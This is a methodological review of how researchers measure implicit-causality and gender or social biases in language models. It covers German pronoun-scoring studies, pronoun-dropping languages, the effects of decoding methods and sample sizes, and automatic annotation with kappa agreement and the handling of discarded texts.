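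Their first metric, completion sensitivity, is the share of prompts in which the more probable of the two pronouns refers to the person whom people prefer. A model that always favoured the object would score 50%, because people favour the object in two of the four combinations of verb type and connective. The scores of 56.0% for GPT-2 and 58.1% for BERT are therefore weak evidence of a human-like bias, and GPT-2 did come close to always favouring the object. After "weil", averaged over names and genders, it favoured the human choice in 98% of prompts with admire-type verbs but only 12% of those with fascinate-type verbs.

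The breakdown by condition uses two more metrics. Subject bias is the share of prompts in which the subject's pronoun is more probable than the object's. Prediction accuracy, called the top-2 score below, is the share of prompts in which "er" or "sie" is among the two most likely next words. Each cell gives the percentage for male subjects, then for female subjects.

| prompt | GPT-2 subject bias | GPT-2 top-2 | BERT subject bias | BERT top-2 |
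|---|---|---|---|---|
| weil, fascinate-type, first names | 0.8 / 39.6 | 100 / 100 | 20.0 / 8.0 | 100 / 100 |
| weil, fascinate-type, surnames | 7.4 / 0.2 | 100 / 100 | 56.4 / 81.8 | 99.8 / 92.8 |
| weil, admire-type, first names | 0.4 / 9.2 | 92.6 / 82.6 | 11.8 / 14.8 | 81.4 / 92.2 |
| weil, admire-type, surnames | 0 / 0 | 87.2 / 46.2 | 26.4 / 52.0 | 89.8 / 95.4 |
| sodass, fascinate-type, first names | 0 / 26.6 | 73.6 / 82.0 | 34.4 / 5.4 | 52.2 / 33.6 |
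| sodass, fascinate-type, surnames | 0 / 0 | 77.8 / 7.2 | 51.8 / 64.0 | 69.8 / 74.4 |
| sodass, admire-type, first names | 13.4 / 36.8 | 100 / 99.2 | 39.8 / 43.6 | 57.8 / 56.8 |
| sodass, admire-type, surnames | 33.0 / 0.4 | 95.8 / 100 | 46.2 / 94.4 | 52.8 / 15.6 |

GPT-2 favoured the object in every condition, though less strongly in some. BERT showed no consistent preference. Replacing first names with surnames raised BERT's subject bias after "weil" from 14% to 69% for fascinate-type verbs and from 13% to 39% for admire-type verbs. Only the increase for fascinate-type verbs brought it closer to people's bias. Zarrieß and colleagues concluded that neither model had a human-like bias.

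The prompts with surnames also help to rule out object-first readings as the cause of GPT-2's object preference. "Herr" becomes "Herrn" when it is the object, so these prompts have only one reading. If object-first readings had caused the preference, it should have weakened with surnames. Instead, it became stronger after "weil" with fascinate-type verbs, where the average subject bias fell from 20% to 4%.

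The lowest top-2 score in the table is 7.2%, for GPT-2 after "sodass" with fascinate-type verbs, surnames and a female subject. In about 93 of 100 such prompts, at least two other words were more likely than either pronoun. The subject bias of 0% is therefore calculated by comparing two pronouns that the model often ranked behind other words. BERT's most extreme subject bias, 94.4%, also occurs where its top-2 score is lowest.

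Zarrieß and colleagues interpret the low scores as a failure to represent complex names and clauses with "sodass", which is rarer than "weil". The rarity of "sodass" can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's top-2 score was 100% for admire-type verbs with the same connective and kind of names. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed. After "Frau Müller faszinierte Herrn Schmidt, sodass", a good continuation could begin with "dieser" (the latter), which refers to Herr Schmidt, as a human continuation probably would. The published scores don't show which words ranked above the pronouns.

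A high top-2 score does not guarantee that the comparison is sound. In the invented example, "er" and "sie" would be the two most likely words as long as no other word had a probability above 0.28, but the pronoun score would still favour the wrong person. The combined probability of the two pronouns would be more informative than their rank.

"Weil" and "sodass" suit the design because a pronoun typically follows them immediately. After "deswegen" (therefore), the verb would come next, as in "deswegen lud er sie ein" (therefore he invited her), and comparing pronouns there would make little sense. GPT-2's top-2 score was above 80% in seven of the eight conditions with "weil", so the choice of words mostly worked as intended. Lookahead is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-2's poor results, and Kankowski and colleagues did not find the human pattern in its finished sentences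 either.

### Languages that leave the pronoun out

In Spanish, "María fascinated Pedro because she was nice" is naturally "María fascinó a Pedro porque era simpática", literally "because was nice", so there is no pronoun to score. Only the feminine adjective at the end, "simpática", shows the gender, and an adjective such as "inteligente" would not show it.

Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, examined what this does to pronoun scores. They tested nine models of the BERT and RoBERTa types in English, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. Most prompts had the form "the man admired the woman because ___ was there", with 14 pairs of nouns in both orders, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two pronouns in the blank. (For Italian, they used the complete sentences from an earlier human experiment.)

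As expected, all four English and Chinese models gave a pronoun for the subject a higher probability after verbs that bias people towards the subject, and a pronoun for the object a higher probability after verbs that bias people towards the object. In the Spanish and Italian models, these effects were small or missing, although human implicit causality is similar across languages. Davis and van Schijndel suspected that these models had learned the bias but that a tendency to avoid subject pronouns was hiding it. In the annotated corpora they checked, pronouns made up 2% of subjects in Spanish and 3% in Italian, compared with 8% in Chinese.

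To test this, they took about 4,000 ordinary sentences per language whose verbs had no subject, inserted a matching pronoun in each and briefly trained the models on them. They alternated the gender of the pronouns and excluded all the test verbs, so the models could hardly learn about implicit causality from the new sentences. As a control, they trained the models on the same sentences without the added pronouns, which made no qualitative difference.

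With the added pronouns, the Spanish model BETO began to show the missing effect for subjects. Two of the Italian models gained the missing effect for objects, and their effect for subjects more than doubled. The third Italian model also improved, but the other Spanish model, RuPERTa, still showed no effect. Davis and van Schijndel then removed subject pronouns from English and Chinese training sentences. This weakened the implicit-causality effects and eliminated one of them in Chinese BERT.

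Part of this could be arithmetic, because the comparison used the pronouns' raw probabilities, and the gap between these grows when both pronouns become more likely. But Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested BETO with a score that depends only on which pronoun is more probable, and this score's correlation with human scores was just 0.13. They suggested that the bias is harder to learn in Spanish because omitted pronouns leave less evidence in the text of whom an explanation is about. The improvement after such limited retraining, though, fits better with the idea that BETO had already learned the bias but the pronoun score did not reveal it.

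Omission is also common in languages unrelated to Spanish and Italian. In Japanese, *To Drop or Not to Drop?* (2024) counted 37% of arguments, such as subjects and objects, as omitted in its corpus. For Mandarin, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a collection in which about 20% of pronouns are omitted, based on 904,996 utterances that each contain one spoken or implied pronoun. The size of the error in a pronoun score depends on how often the models themselves omit pronouns. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) tests whether models understand omitted pronouns, but leaves when models omit them to future work.

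### Repairs within probability scoring

The easiest repair is to score more words. A researcher could count "ihn" for Maria, since Peter can't be both the object and the subject in the example with his sister. But this would misclassify "weil ihn ihre Stimme beeindruckte", and it would correct the score only when the subject of the main clause is a woman. When the subject is a man, as in "Peter faszinierte Maria, weil", the corresponding object pronoun is "sie", which the score already counts for Maria.

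Another option is to fix the end of the clause. In "weil ___ klug war", the singular verb "war" rules out "they", and the adjective means the blank can't be an object. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues used a fill-in prompt of this kind with a German BERT and found a correlation of 0.54 with human scores for 100 verbs. Their result is more orderly than that of Zarrieß and colleagues, but the two studies used different metrics, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference. (In English, BERT-type models often filled the blank with a full stop if nothing followed it.) The drawback of fixing the ending is that the researcher determines the kind of sentence. The score measures whom the model prefers in that sentence, which the model might not have produced on its own.

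Comparing whole sentences can also capture subjects that come late. *Do language models capture implied discourse meanings?* (2024) used this method, with length normalisation, to compare Korean answers that differed in the marker attached to the object. A German study could likewise compare "weil ihn Maria an seine Schwester erinnerte" with "weil er Maria an ihren Bruder erinnerte". But these are only two of the many sentences the model might write, and they also differ in content, so a preference for one might reflect the mention of a brother or sister rather than the choice of subject.

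The sum over all continuations would avoid this problem, but nobody can calculate it exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) studies how to estimate related quantities, such as the probability that one token will appear before another, and *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) develops a general framework for such questions. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) proposes running the language model once on the prompt and using a simpler statistical model to approximate what comes later. These methods suit events defined by tokens, such as "er" appearing before "sie". But being the subject is a grammatical role, and in "weil ihn Maria an seine Schwester erinnerte" the subject is Maria and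 neither "er" nor "sie" appears.

A researcher can still follow the most likely openings for a few tokens. For instance, multiplying the probability of "ihn" by the probability of "Maria" after "ihn" gives the probability of "ihn Maria". The probability left unclassified limits the possible error. If the explored openings assign 0.40 to Maria and 0.35 to Peter and leave 0.10 unclassified, with the rest about neither, Maria's share of their combined probability must lie between 47% and 59%. Such a range is often enough to show that a preference is weak, but not which person it favors.

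Researchers can also combine the two methods by reading the exact probability of each first word and generating sentences only to find out who their subjects are. In the invented example, the 32% of sentences that begin with "er" would need no sampling, so researchers could sample only sentences that begin with "sie" or other words. Someone would still have to annotate the generated sentences.

No study discussed here has measured how often lookahead changes the result. Kankowski and colleagues explain why it might, and repeat the point in their study of instruction tuning, but they do not report in either study how many continuations had a late subject or what a pronoun score would have shown for the same models. The word-order corpora can't be used to estimate this, because they start from clauses with a noun subject, and people mostly use a pronoun after "weil". But the sentences generated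 in the instruction-tuning study are public, so the effect could be estimated for the first time without a new experiment, by counting the subjects that do not directly follow the connective and recalculating each preference from the first words alone.

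## How are complete continuations generated, and how much does the decoding method matter?

Letting a model finish its sentences solves the problem of late subjects, but the researcher must then choose a decoding method. Two researchers can give the same model the same prompts and still count different shares of continuations about Maria if their programs use different rules to turn the model's probabilities into text.

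### The main decoding methods

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token. It involves no chance, so a prompt always leads to the same text.

*Sampling* picks the next token at random, as described in the first section. A setting called the temperature, T, can sharpen or flatten the probabilities first. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the formula, in which the program divides every raw score by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

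P_T(w | prompt) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

*Nucleus sampling*, or top-p sampling, excludes unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, and samples from that set. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.9 to 0.95 for p.

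*Typical sampling* also draws from a reduced set. It calculates the expected surprisal of the next token, then adds tokens to the set, starting with those whose surprisal is closest to that value, until their total probability reaches a threshold. This can exclude a very predictable token as well as very unlikely ones.

*Beam search* looks for a single text with a high total probability. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts (the beams), say ten, extends each with possible next tokens, and keeps the ten results with the highest total log-probability. Because longer texts have lower totals, programs often divide the total by the text's length raised to an exponent that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.6 and 1. Beam search can find a text whose first token was only the second most likely, which greedy decoding would miss.

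*Diverse beam search* splits the beams into groups to make the results less alike. The groups choose their tokens one after another, and a token's score drops by a fixed penalty for each earlier group that chose it at the same position.

### What happens to a 60/40 preference

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 60% and the only other option 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Sampling at a temperature of T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.7, they become 1.78 to 1, and the first option appears in about 64% of texts. The table compares this result with other methods and with a stronger preference.

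| decoding method | share of the first option if its probability is 60% | if its probability is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 90% |
| sampling, temperature 0.7 | 64% | 96% |
| sampling, temperature 0.2 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| nucleus sampling, p = 0.85 | 60% | 100% |
| greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

Nucleus sampling does not change the 60/40 split, because both options are needed to reach 85%, but it removes the option with a probability of 10%. Only sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed gives proportions that estimate the model's own distribution in every case.

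A low temperature usually exaggerates a preference, but it can also reverse one. In the invented example from the first section, "she" had a probability of 0.30 and "he" 0.20, and three quarters of the sentences with other openings were about Peter. Suppose these other openings are fifty words with a probability of 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.7, their combined share falls from 50% to 20%, while that of "she" rises to 51%. If three quarters of the sentences with other openings are still about Peter, 56% of all sentences are about Mary, compared with 42.5% under unmodified sampling. Peter's share falls because many of the sentences about him begin with words that each have a low probability, and a low temperature makes such words even less likely.

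Unmodified sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely word that spoils the sentence. A researcher could limit the damage by sampling without modification until the subject is visible and then using a more cautious method for the rest.

### How many samples are enough?

Sampling also introduces random error. If the true share is p and the researcher draws n independent samples, the standard error of the measured share is

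√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the true share is one half, a share estimated from 30 sampled continuations has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. About 95% of such estimates would fall between 32% and 68%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many samples.

*SPAGBias* (Su, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether men or women were more likely to be found in each of 62 places, such as kitchens and garages. It repeated each question 30 times at a temperature of 1, then tested each place for a significant preference. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level finds a preference only if at least 21 of the 30 answers agree. If a model names men 60% of the time, the test would miss that preference in more than four out of five experiments. A DeepSeek model had a significant preference for 32 of the places, but its answers about the other 30 could still be moderately biased.

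The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Stories about the same occupation tend to resemble each other, so a study that pools several occupations has a larger error than the formula gives for the total number of stories. To allow for this, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) calculated the confidence intervals in *Who Gets Unmasked?* by resampling whole occupations instead of single stories.

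The formula doesn't work for beam search. Running the same search 30 times gives 30 copies of one text, so the standard error would appear to be zero, but this would not be evidence of the model's preference. Using the ten texts from a single search doesn't solve the problem, because the program selected them for their high scores. A model's most probable sentence could be a stock phrase about Mary even if the model wrote mostly about Peter, in many different ways.

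In diverse beam search, the penalty partly determines the proportions. Suppose "er" and "sie" are the only possible first words, ten groups choose one after another, and the penalty is 0.6. If "er" has a probability of 60%, the penalty makes the groups alternate between the two words, starting with "er". Each word then begins five texts, although the model's probabilities correspond to six and four. If "er" has a probability of 90%, seven texts begin with "er" and three with "sie", although the probabilities correspond to nine and one.

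### Three decoding methods on the same German prompts

Sieker and colleagues tested how the decoding method affects implicit causality. They used four fascinate-type and four admire-type verbs with two models, a German GPT-2 and the multilingual mGPT. Some prompts were plain, such as the German for "Clara inspired Vincent because", and others already named a cause, such as Clara's innovative lecture. The table gives the percentage of continuations with a bias-congruent pronoun.

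| model and prompt | diverse beam search | nucleus sampling | typical sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fascinate-type, plain | 62.5 | 25 | 75 |
| GPT-2, fascinate-type, extended | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-2, admire-type, plain | 50 | 75 | 87.5 |
| GPT-2, admire-type, extended | 50 | 100 | 87.5 |
| mGPT, fascinate-type, plain | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |
| mGPT, fascinate-type, extended | 87.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
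| mGPT, admire-type, plain | 75 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| mGPT, admire-type, extended | 75 | 100 | 87.5 |

Each cell appears to rest on only eight continuations, because every percentage is a multiple of 12.5 and the 96 rated continuations per model divide evenly into twelve cells. In the first row, the same model on the same prompts seems to have a human-like bias under two methods (five and six of eight continuations) and the opposite bias under the other (two of eight). Even the gap between two and six is compatible with chance (p = 0.13 in Fisher's exact test).

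The pattern across rows is stronger evidence. After fascinate-type verbs, nucleus sampling has the lowest score in all four rows, with 12 bias-congruent continuations out of 32, compared with 24 for typical sampling and 22 for diverse beam search. After admire-type verbs, it has 29 out of 32, compared with 20 for diverse beam search. Nucleus sampling seems to have produced more continuations about the object after both types of verb, but with only eight verbs, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

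None of the three columns estimates the models' own distributions. Both sampling methods removed tokens and used a temperature of 0.7. Sieker and colleagues had chosen the settings that made continuations of other prompts most similar to human ones. That is a sensible goal for a study of text quality, but it does not preserve the proportions in the models' distributions.

### Reading the percentages from diverse beam search

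Kankowski and colleagues chose diverse beam search for their ten models because human raters in Sieker and colleagues' study had generally preferred its continuations. They considered a comparison of decoding methods beyond the scope of their paper. Like Sieker and colleagues, they used ten beams in ten groups, so each group had one beam. The first group receives no diversity penalty, so it in effect decoded greedily.

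Their 6,080 continuations per model come from 38 verbs, two connectives, 40 pairs of names and two gender orders, with one continuation per prompt. A percentage from this design is the share of prompts for which the search produced a text about a given person. It shows how consistently the continuations are about that person when the names change. The human percentages, by contrast, reflect the variety of continuations that different people write.

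This matters for two of their main findings. All ten models favoured the object more than people do, and after "weil" only one showed a significant difference between fascinate-type and admire-type verbs. Suppose a model's probability of writing about the object is 70% after one type of verb and 55% after the other. A decoder that always chose the more likely person would choose the object every time, which would exaggerate the object preference and hide the 15-point effect of the verb. Diverse beam search is less extreme, and it did not hide every effect, since nine models showed a significant difference between the two types after "sodass". But the missing effect after "weil" is weaker evidence about the models' probabilities than it would be under unmodified sampling.

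The error bars also need careful interpretation because Kankowski and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between verbs but otherwise treats continuations as independent, even when they share a pair of names. Each pair appears in 152 prompts, so one unusual pair could affect many continuations. Their analysis can estimate how much the results would vary with other verbs and, to some extent, other names, but not how often the language model would write about Maria if it continued the same prompt repeatedly.

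### Decoding in tests of social bias

Researchers noticed the same problem in open-ended tests of social bias several years ago. *An analysis of the effects of decoding algorithms on fairness* found that changing the temperature or the rule for removing tokens could significantly change a model's fairness scores. Settings that made the texts more varied also produced a larger share of negative ones. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) cites similar reports that decoding settings distort fairness evaluations, including one by Akyürek and colleagues (2022).

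In recent studies, the effect of decoding settings on bias ranges from clear to almost none. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), the share of biased programs written by Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 51% at a temperature of 0 to 43% at 1, while the share for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, hardly changed. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) compared temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 and found modest shifts in a model's choice of pronouns and a weaker correlation with stereotypes at the higher temperature. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Pandey and Chhetri, 2026) tested seven models on stereotypes from Nepal and found that the rate of stereotypical completions stayed between 74.0% and 75.5% across decoding settings.

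Small effects like these are consistent with the arithmetic above. Che and colleagues had Qwen2.5 write stories about workers in 60 occupations, and greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. If every prompt had given a woman a probability of 78.6%, greedy decoding would have made nearly all the protagonists women. Most prompts probably already led almost always to a woman or almost always to a man, which left little for the decoding method to change. Opposite changes for different occupations could also have cancelled out in the average.

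Taking the most common of several answers can have the same effect as lowering the temperature. *DIF* (2025) reports that changing the temperature added noise to bias scores without a clear pattern, but it used the most common of three answers to each question. With two possible answers, this alone turns a 60% preference into 65%.

The choice of prompts can matter more than the decoding method. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, generated 3,200 texts with Qwen2.5 about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted texts with words such as "submissive" or "aggressive". For the group with the highest rate, the share of such texts was 23% when the prompts asked for a story and 4% when they asked for a personnel memo. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7, with a slightly higher top-p threshold, changed the rates of the four groups by between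 −0.2 and +2.3 percentage points. (The word list is crude, since it also includes "traditional" and "quiet".)

In a second test, Vladimirova and colleagues asked Mistral Small to guess which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a manager and which an assistant. With one set of background details, the model chose Elena as manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26% at the lower temperature. At the higher temperature, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Vladimirova and colleagues describe this as a flipped verdict, but with 50 answers per setting, Philippe's lead is a single answer. The higher temperature removed Elena's lead without establishing one for Philippe. Wording mattered here too. At the lower temperature, Elena's share ranged from 0% to 100% across ten combinations of phrasing and name order, though each combination had only five answers.

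Decoding has a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Che and colleagues studied one of them, LLaDA, whose default program draws a token for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probability. As a result, it often discards a "she" drawn where "he" is more likely. It also tends to write male-leaning context before it fills in the first pronoun. In stories about a manager, LLaDA's own probability of a female protagonist was 66%, but only 21% of the finished stories had one. Setting the temperature to 1 does not solve this, because the program still keeps the most probable draws. Saito and colleagues tested three diffusion models with 24 settings each, and the settings changed both the bias scores and which model appeared most biased.

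### Forcing the first word

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens the program may choose at a given position. The program sets the probability of every other token there to zero and then continues as usual. Kankowski and colleagues used it to imitate an experiment in which participants had to write about a particular person, because base models do not reliably follow such instructions. To obtain continuations about Maria, they allowed only "sie", "Maria" or "diese" (this one) directly after the connective. For Peter, they allowed the corresponding masculine forms.

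Constrained decoding lets researchers study how a model refers to someone, for instance by pronoun or by name, even when it would rarely mention that person unprompted. If only 2% of continuations begin with "er", 1,000 unmodified samples contain about 20 of them, but constrained decoding can produce as many as researchers need. These texts can't be used to measure how often the model mentions each person, because the researchers have already decided that. In German, the constraint also excludes sentences such as "weil ihn Maria an seine Schwester erinnerte", and a forced "sie" may still be the object.

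To recover the model's preference, the researcher would have to weight the continuations by the exact probabilities of their first words, as in the combined method from the previous section. Che and colleagues instead used a related technique to control the gender balance. Their program chooses the protagonist's gender at random and places the matching pronoun before the model writes anything else. When the target was equal numbers of women and men, the share of female protagonists was within 1.4 percentage points of 50% in both LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model.

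## How are continuations annotated, and what do errors and discarded texts do to the result?

Generated continuations must be labelled before they can be used as data. Kankowski and colleagues had 60,800, too many to label by hand, so they used a program. They also ran it on Solstad and Bott's human continuations so that both sets were labelled in the same way.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a model completes "Maria faszinierte Peter, weil" with "ihn Maria an seine Schwester erinnerte" (because Maria reminded him of his sister). The program handles it in five steps:

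1. It runs spaCy, a free software library for analysing text, to find the grammatical role of each word. Here "Maria" is the subject of "erinnerte" and "ihn" is an object.
2. It extracts the subject, "Maria".
3. It matches the subject to a person in the prompt, by name or, if the subject is a pronoun, by gender.
4. It records the form of the expression, in this case a repeated name.
5. It keeps the sentence if the subject refers to exactly one of the two people, and otherwise discards it.

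Matching by gender fails if the model treats "Maria" as a man's name. Kankowski and colleagues therefore dropped any name that German GPT-2 followed with the wrong pronoun in 5% or more of simple test sentences.

The program thus finds late subjects, but it ignores people who are not subjects, because syntax alone doesn't show whom an object refers to. This rule excludes sentences such as "weil ihn ihre Stimme beeindruckte" (because her voice impressed him). People often fascinate others or earn their admiration through a voice, a joke or an act of courage. The rule may therefore remove mainly sentences about the person who caused the feeling, which are the bias-congruent ones after "weil".

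Human annotators can also judge whether a sentence makes sense. The program accepts any sentence in which spaCy finds a complete structure, including some ungrammatical ones.

Annotators usually determine how two clauses are linked by inserting connectives. If someone continues "Maria faszinierte Peter," (Maria fascinated Peter) with "sie war klug" (she was clever), "because" fits between the clauses and "and so" does not, so the continuation is an explanation. With "er lud sie zum Essen ein" (he invited her to dinner), "and so" fits better, which makes it a consequence. Contrasts can be tested with "but" and sequences with "afterwards".

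Kankowski and colleagues did not automate this test, because earlier studies had found that language models make surprisingly many errors when choosing connectives. Their program instead looks up the connective at the start of the continuation in DiMLex, a lexicon that lists the kinds of link each German connective can express. To elicit more connectives, they ended these prompts with a comma instead of the usual full stop. *DiscoTrack* (2025) has since made choosing an unstated connective a benchmark task for language models.

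### Agreement with human annotators

Two annotators can agree often by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share we would expect if both annotators assigned their labels at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

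Suppose two annotators agree on 92.5% of sentences. If each labels half the sentences "subject" and half "object", the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 50% and kappa is .85. If each chooses "object" 90% of the time, p_e is 82% and kappa is only .58. The same rate of error would give a lower kappa for a model that nearly always writes about the object.

Kankowski and colleagues compared their program with human annotators on three tasks:

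| label | kappa | kappa on a restricted set |
|---|---|---|
| person the subject refers to | .85 | .89 (sensible sentences only) |
| explanation or not | .68 | .86 (without main clauses that lack a connective) |
| form of the expression | .74 | .94 (sensible sentences only) |

They also report a kappa of .996 for the first task on data from a second experiment. The human annotators had labelled only sensible sentences, while the program labelled everything it could parse, so the restricted figures better show whether the program identifies the right person or form.

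The figure of .68 is low because the program ignores main clauses without a connective, such as "sie war klug". In the human continuations after a comma, the annotator found 859 explanations, and 182 of them (21%) had no explicit connective. On a sample of 200 of these continuations, two human annotators reached a kappa of .75. The program's .86 is higher, but this doesn't show that it is more reliable than a person, because the annotators had to choose among eight labels and the program's figure covers only two.

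All of these figures come from sentences written by people. The program's accuracy on model-written text is unknown and could well be lower, because small models sometimes repeat themselves or produce sentences that a parser can misread. Kankowski and colleagues used the same approach in their study of instruction tuning, and their reported kappas of .85 and .86 also come from human data. Checking 200 continuations from each model by hand would remove most of this uncertainty. If the program were right in 93% of them, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points.

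### What discarded texts can hide

Across the ten models, Kankowski and colleagues excluded between 5.9% and 26.3% of the continuations from the analysis of coreference, because the first referring expression did not pick out exactly one of the two people. If a share d of the texts is missing and a share s of the remaining ones is about the prompt's subject, the share among all texts must lie between

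(1 − d)s and (1 − d)s + d.

If s = 60%, the range is 44% to 71% with 26.3% missing, but only 56% to 62% with 5.9% missing. The wider range includes both a preference for the object and a strong preference for the subject.

These are worst cases. Leaving out a sentence about both people or about the weather is reasonable if the question is whom the model prefers when it mentions only one of them. The worst cases matter if the program also discards sentences such as the one about Maria's voice, or if researchers rank models. A model with a subject share of 60% but 26.3% of its texts missing may mention the subject less often than a model with a share of 50% and 5.9% missing, for which the range is 47% to 53%.

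For clause links, the exclusions were far larger, between 39.9% and 77.1%. If 30% of the worst-affected model's remaining continuations were explanations (an invented figure), the share among all its continuations could be anywhere from 7% to 84%, depending on how many of the excluded ones were explanations.

Reading the discarded texts narrows the range considerably. In this model, 58.1% of the continuations were relative clauses and 6.3% were main clauses without a connective. Kankowski and colleagues had planned to count relative clauses that give a reason, as in "Peter admired Mary, who was very good at chess". They dropped this plan after finding that the models did not reliably write them and instead produced clauses like "Lisa admired Steven, who stayed close to her house". If none of the relative clauses is an explanation, the upper limit falls from 84% to 26%.

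The same program excludes different kinds of text from the human and model continuations. It discards many of people's explanations because they are main clauses without a connective. The models rarely wrote such clauses, and the program discarded mostly relative clauses from their texts. The remaining human and model texts have therefore been selected differently, which affects any comparison between them.

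The newer models in the instruction-tuning study caused fewer problems. Kankowski and colleagues removed 1–15% of the continuations from the coreference analysis and 8–51% from the analysis of clause links. If 15% are removed and 60% of the rest refer to the subject, the subject share among all continuations could be anywhere from 51% to 66%, depending on how many of the removed ones referred to the subject.

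### Texts without a pronoun

Researchers who study social bias often label texts by counting pronouns, and they need a rule for texts that contain none. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, had models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for language learners, each about a person in a given occupation. They dropped texts without gendered pronouns, labelled a text "male" if more than half of its pronouns were male, and labelled all others "female". A text with one "he" and one "she" therefore counts as female. Ties are probably rare in long stories, but they could matter in short texts.

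Dropping texts can make a mostly neutral model look extreme. If a model writes 80 stories about a plumber without gendered pronouns and 20 with "he", dropping the 80 gives a score of 100% male. The model has a preference, but the score does not show that it avoids gender in four out of five stories.

Subramonian and colleagues used a different rule in their study of misgendering. They automatically compared the first pronoun in each generated text with the person's stated pronoun and recorded an error if the two differed. They counted a text without a pronoun as correct, since it misgenders nobody. But when they turned generated texts into templates for probability scoring, they had to discard those without a pronoun because there was nothing to replace.

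The choice between the two rules can decide whether a model appears to treat people equally. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about people who use "she" and 100 about people who use "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun (the numbers are invented):

| | "she" | "xe" |
|---|---|---|
| correct pronoun | 90 | 40 |
| wrong pronoun | 8 | 8 |
| no pronoun | 2 | 52 |
| error rate if texts without a pronoun count as correct | 8.0% | 8.0% |
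| error rate if they are dropped | 8.2% | 16.7% |

The model appears to treat people equally if texts without a pronoun are counted as correct, but it appears to make twice as many errors with "xe" if those texts are dropped. This situation is realistic because Subramonian and colleagues found that models often repeated a name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, and that the largest Llama model did so particularly for people who use "xe". Reporting all three categories (correct pronoun, incorrect pronoun and no pronoun), as they did when labelling by hand, avoids the problem.

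Subramonian and colleagues' hand labels for 2,400 texts also revealed errors in the first-pronoun rule. It missed texts that began with the right pronoun and later switched to a wrong one. It also recorded errors where there were none, for instance when the first pronoun referred to another person, or when "them" referred to things that people try to remember. The two human annotators agreed on 96% of a sample of 200 texts, and for many models the rule agreed with the human labels less often than that. A program that resolves coreference might have avoided some of these mistakes, but the researchers decided against using one because such programs can fail to recognise newer pronouns and certain names.

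### Why the pattern of errors matters

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which push the labels in no particular direction, from systematic ones, which distort them in a predictable way. Suppose an annotator swaps "subject" and "object" at random in a share e of sentences. A true subject share p then becomes

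p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p,

so every difference between two conditions shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% random errors, the 83-point difference between the two verb types in Solstad and Bott's data after "weil" would shrink to 67 points, which is smaller but still unmistakable.

Systematic errors can produce a false effect. Suppose a model writes about the subject in 60% of cases regardless of gender, but the parser sometimes mistakes the object "sie" (her) for the subject "sie" (she), so the program assigns 10% of the sentences about the man to the woman. The measured subject share is then 64% when the subject is a woman and 54% when the subject is a man. The model appears to have a gender preference, although only 5% of the labels are wrong on average.

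Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, use a simulation to show that a more accurate annotator can distort a result more than a less accurate one. They invented 10,000 patient records, some of which mention a side effect, and estimated how much a new drug raised the risk. The true effect on their scale was 1.0.

| simulated annotator | accuracy | estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
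| misses side effects mainly in patients who took the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| misses side effects mainly in the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The same would happen in a study of social bias if the annotator overlooked stereotypes more often in stories about women than in stories about men. Researchers cannot rule this out with a single accuracy figure, so they should check accuracy separately for each group they want to compare.

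### Classifiers and language models as annotators

Pronoun counts can't show whether a text portrays someone with respect. Many studies assess this with a classifier, a model trained on hand-labelled texts to assign a category. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses one that measures regard, or how favourably a text presents a social group. Tools that measure sentiment (the emotional tone of words) often rate "The man worked as a pimp" as neutral, but the regard classifier rates it as negative because the occupation is stigmatised.

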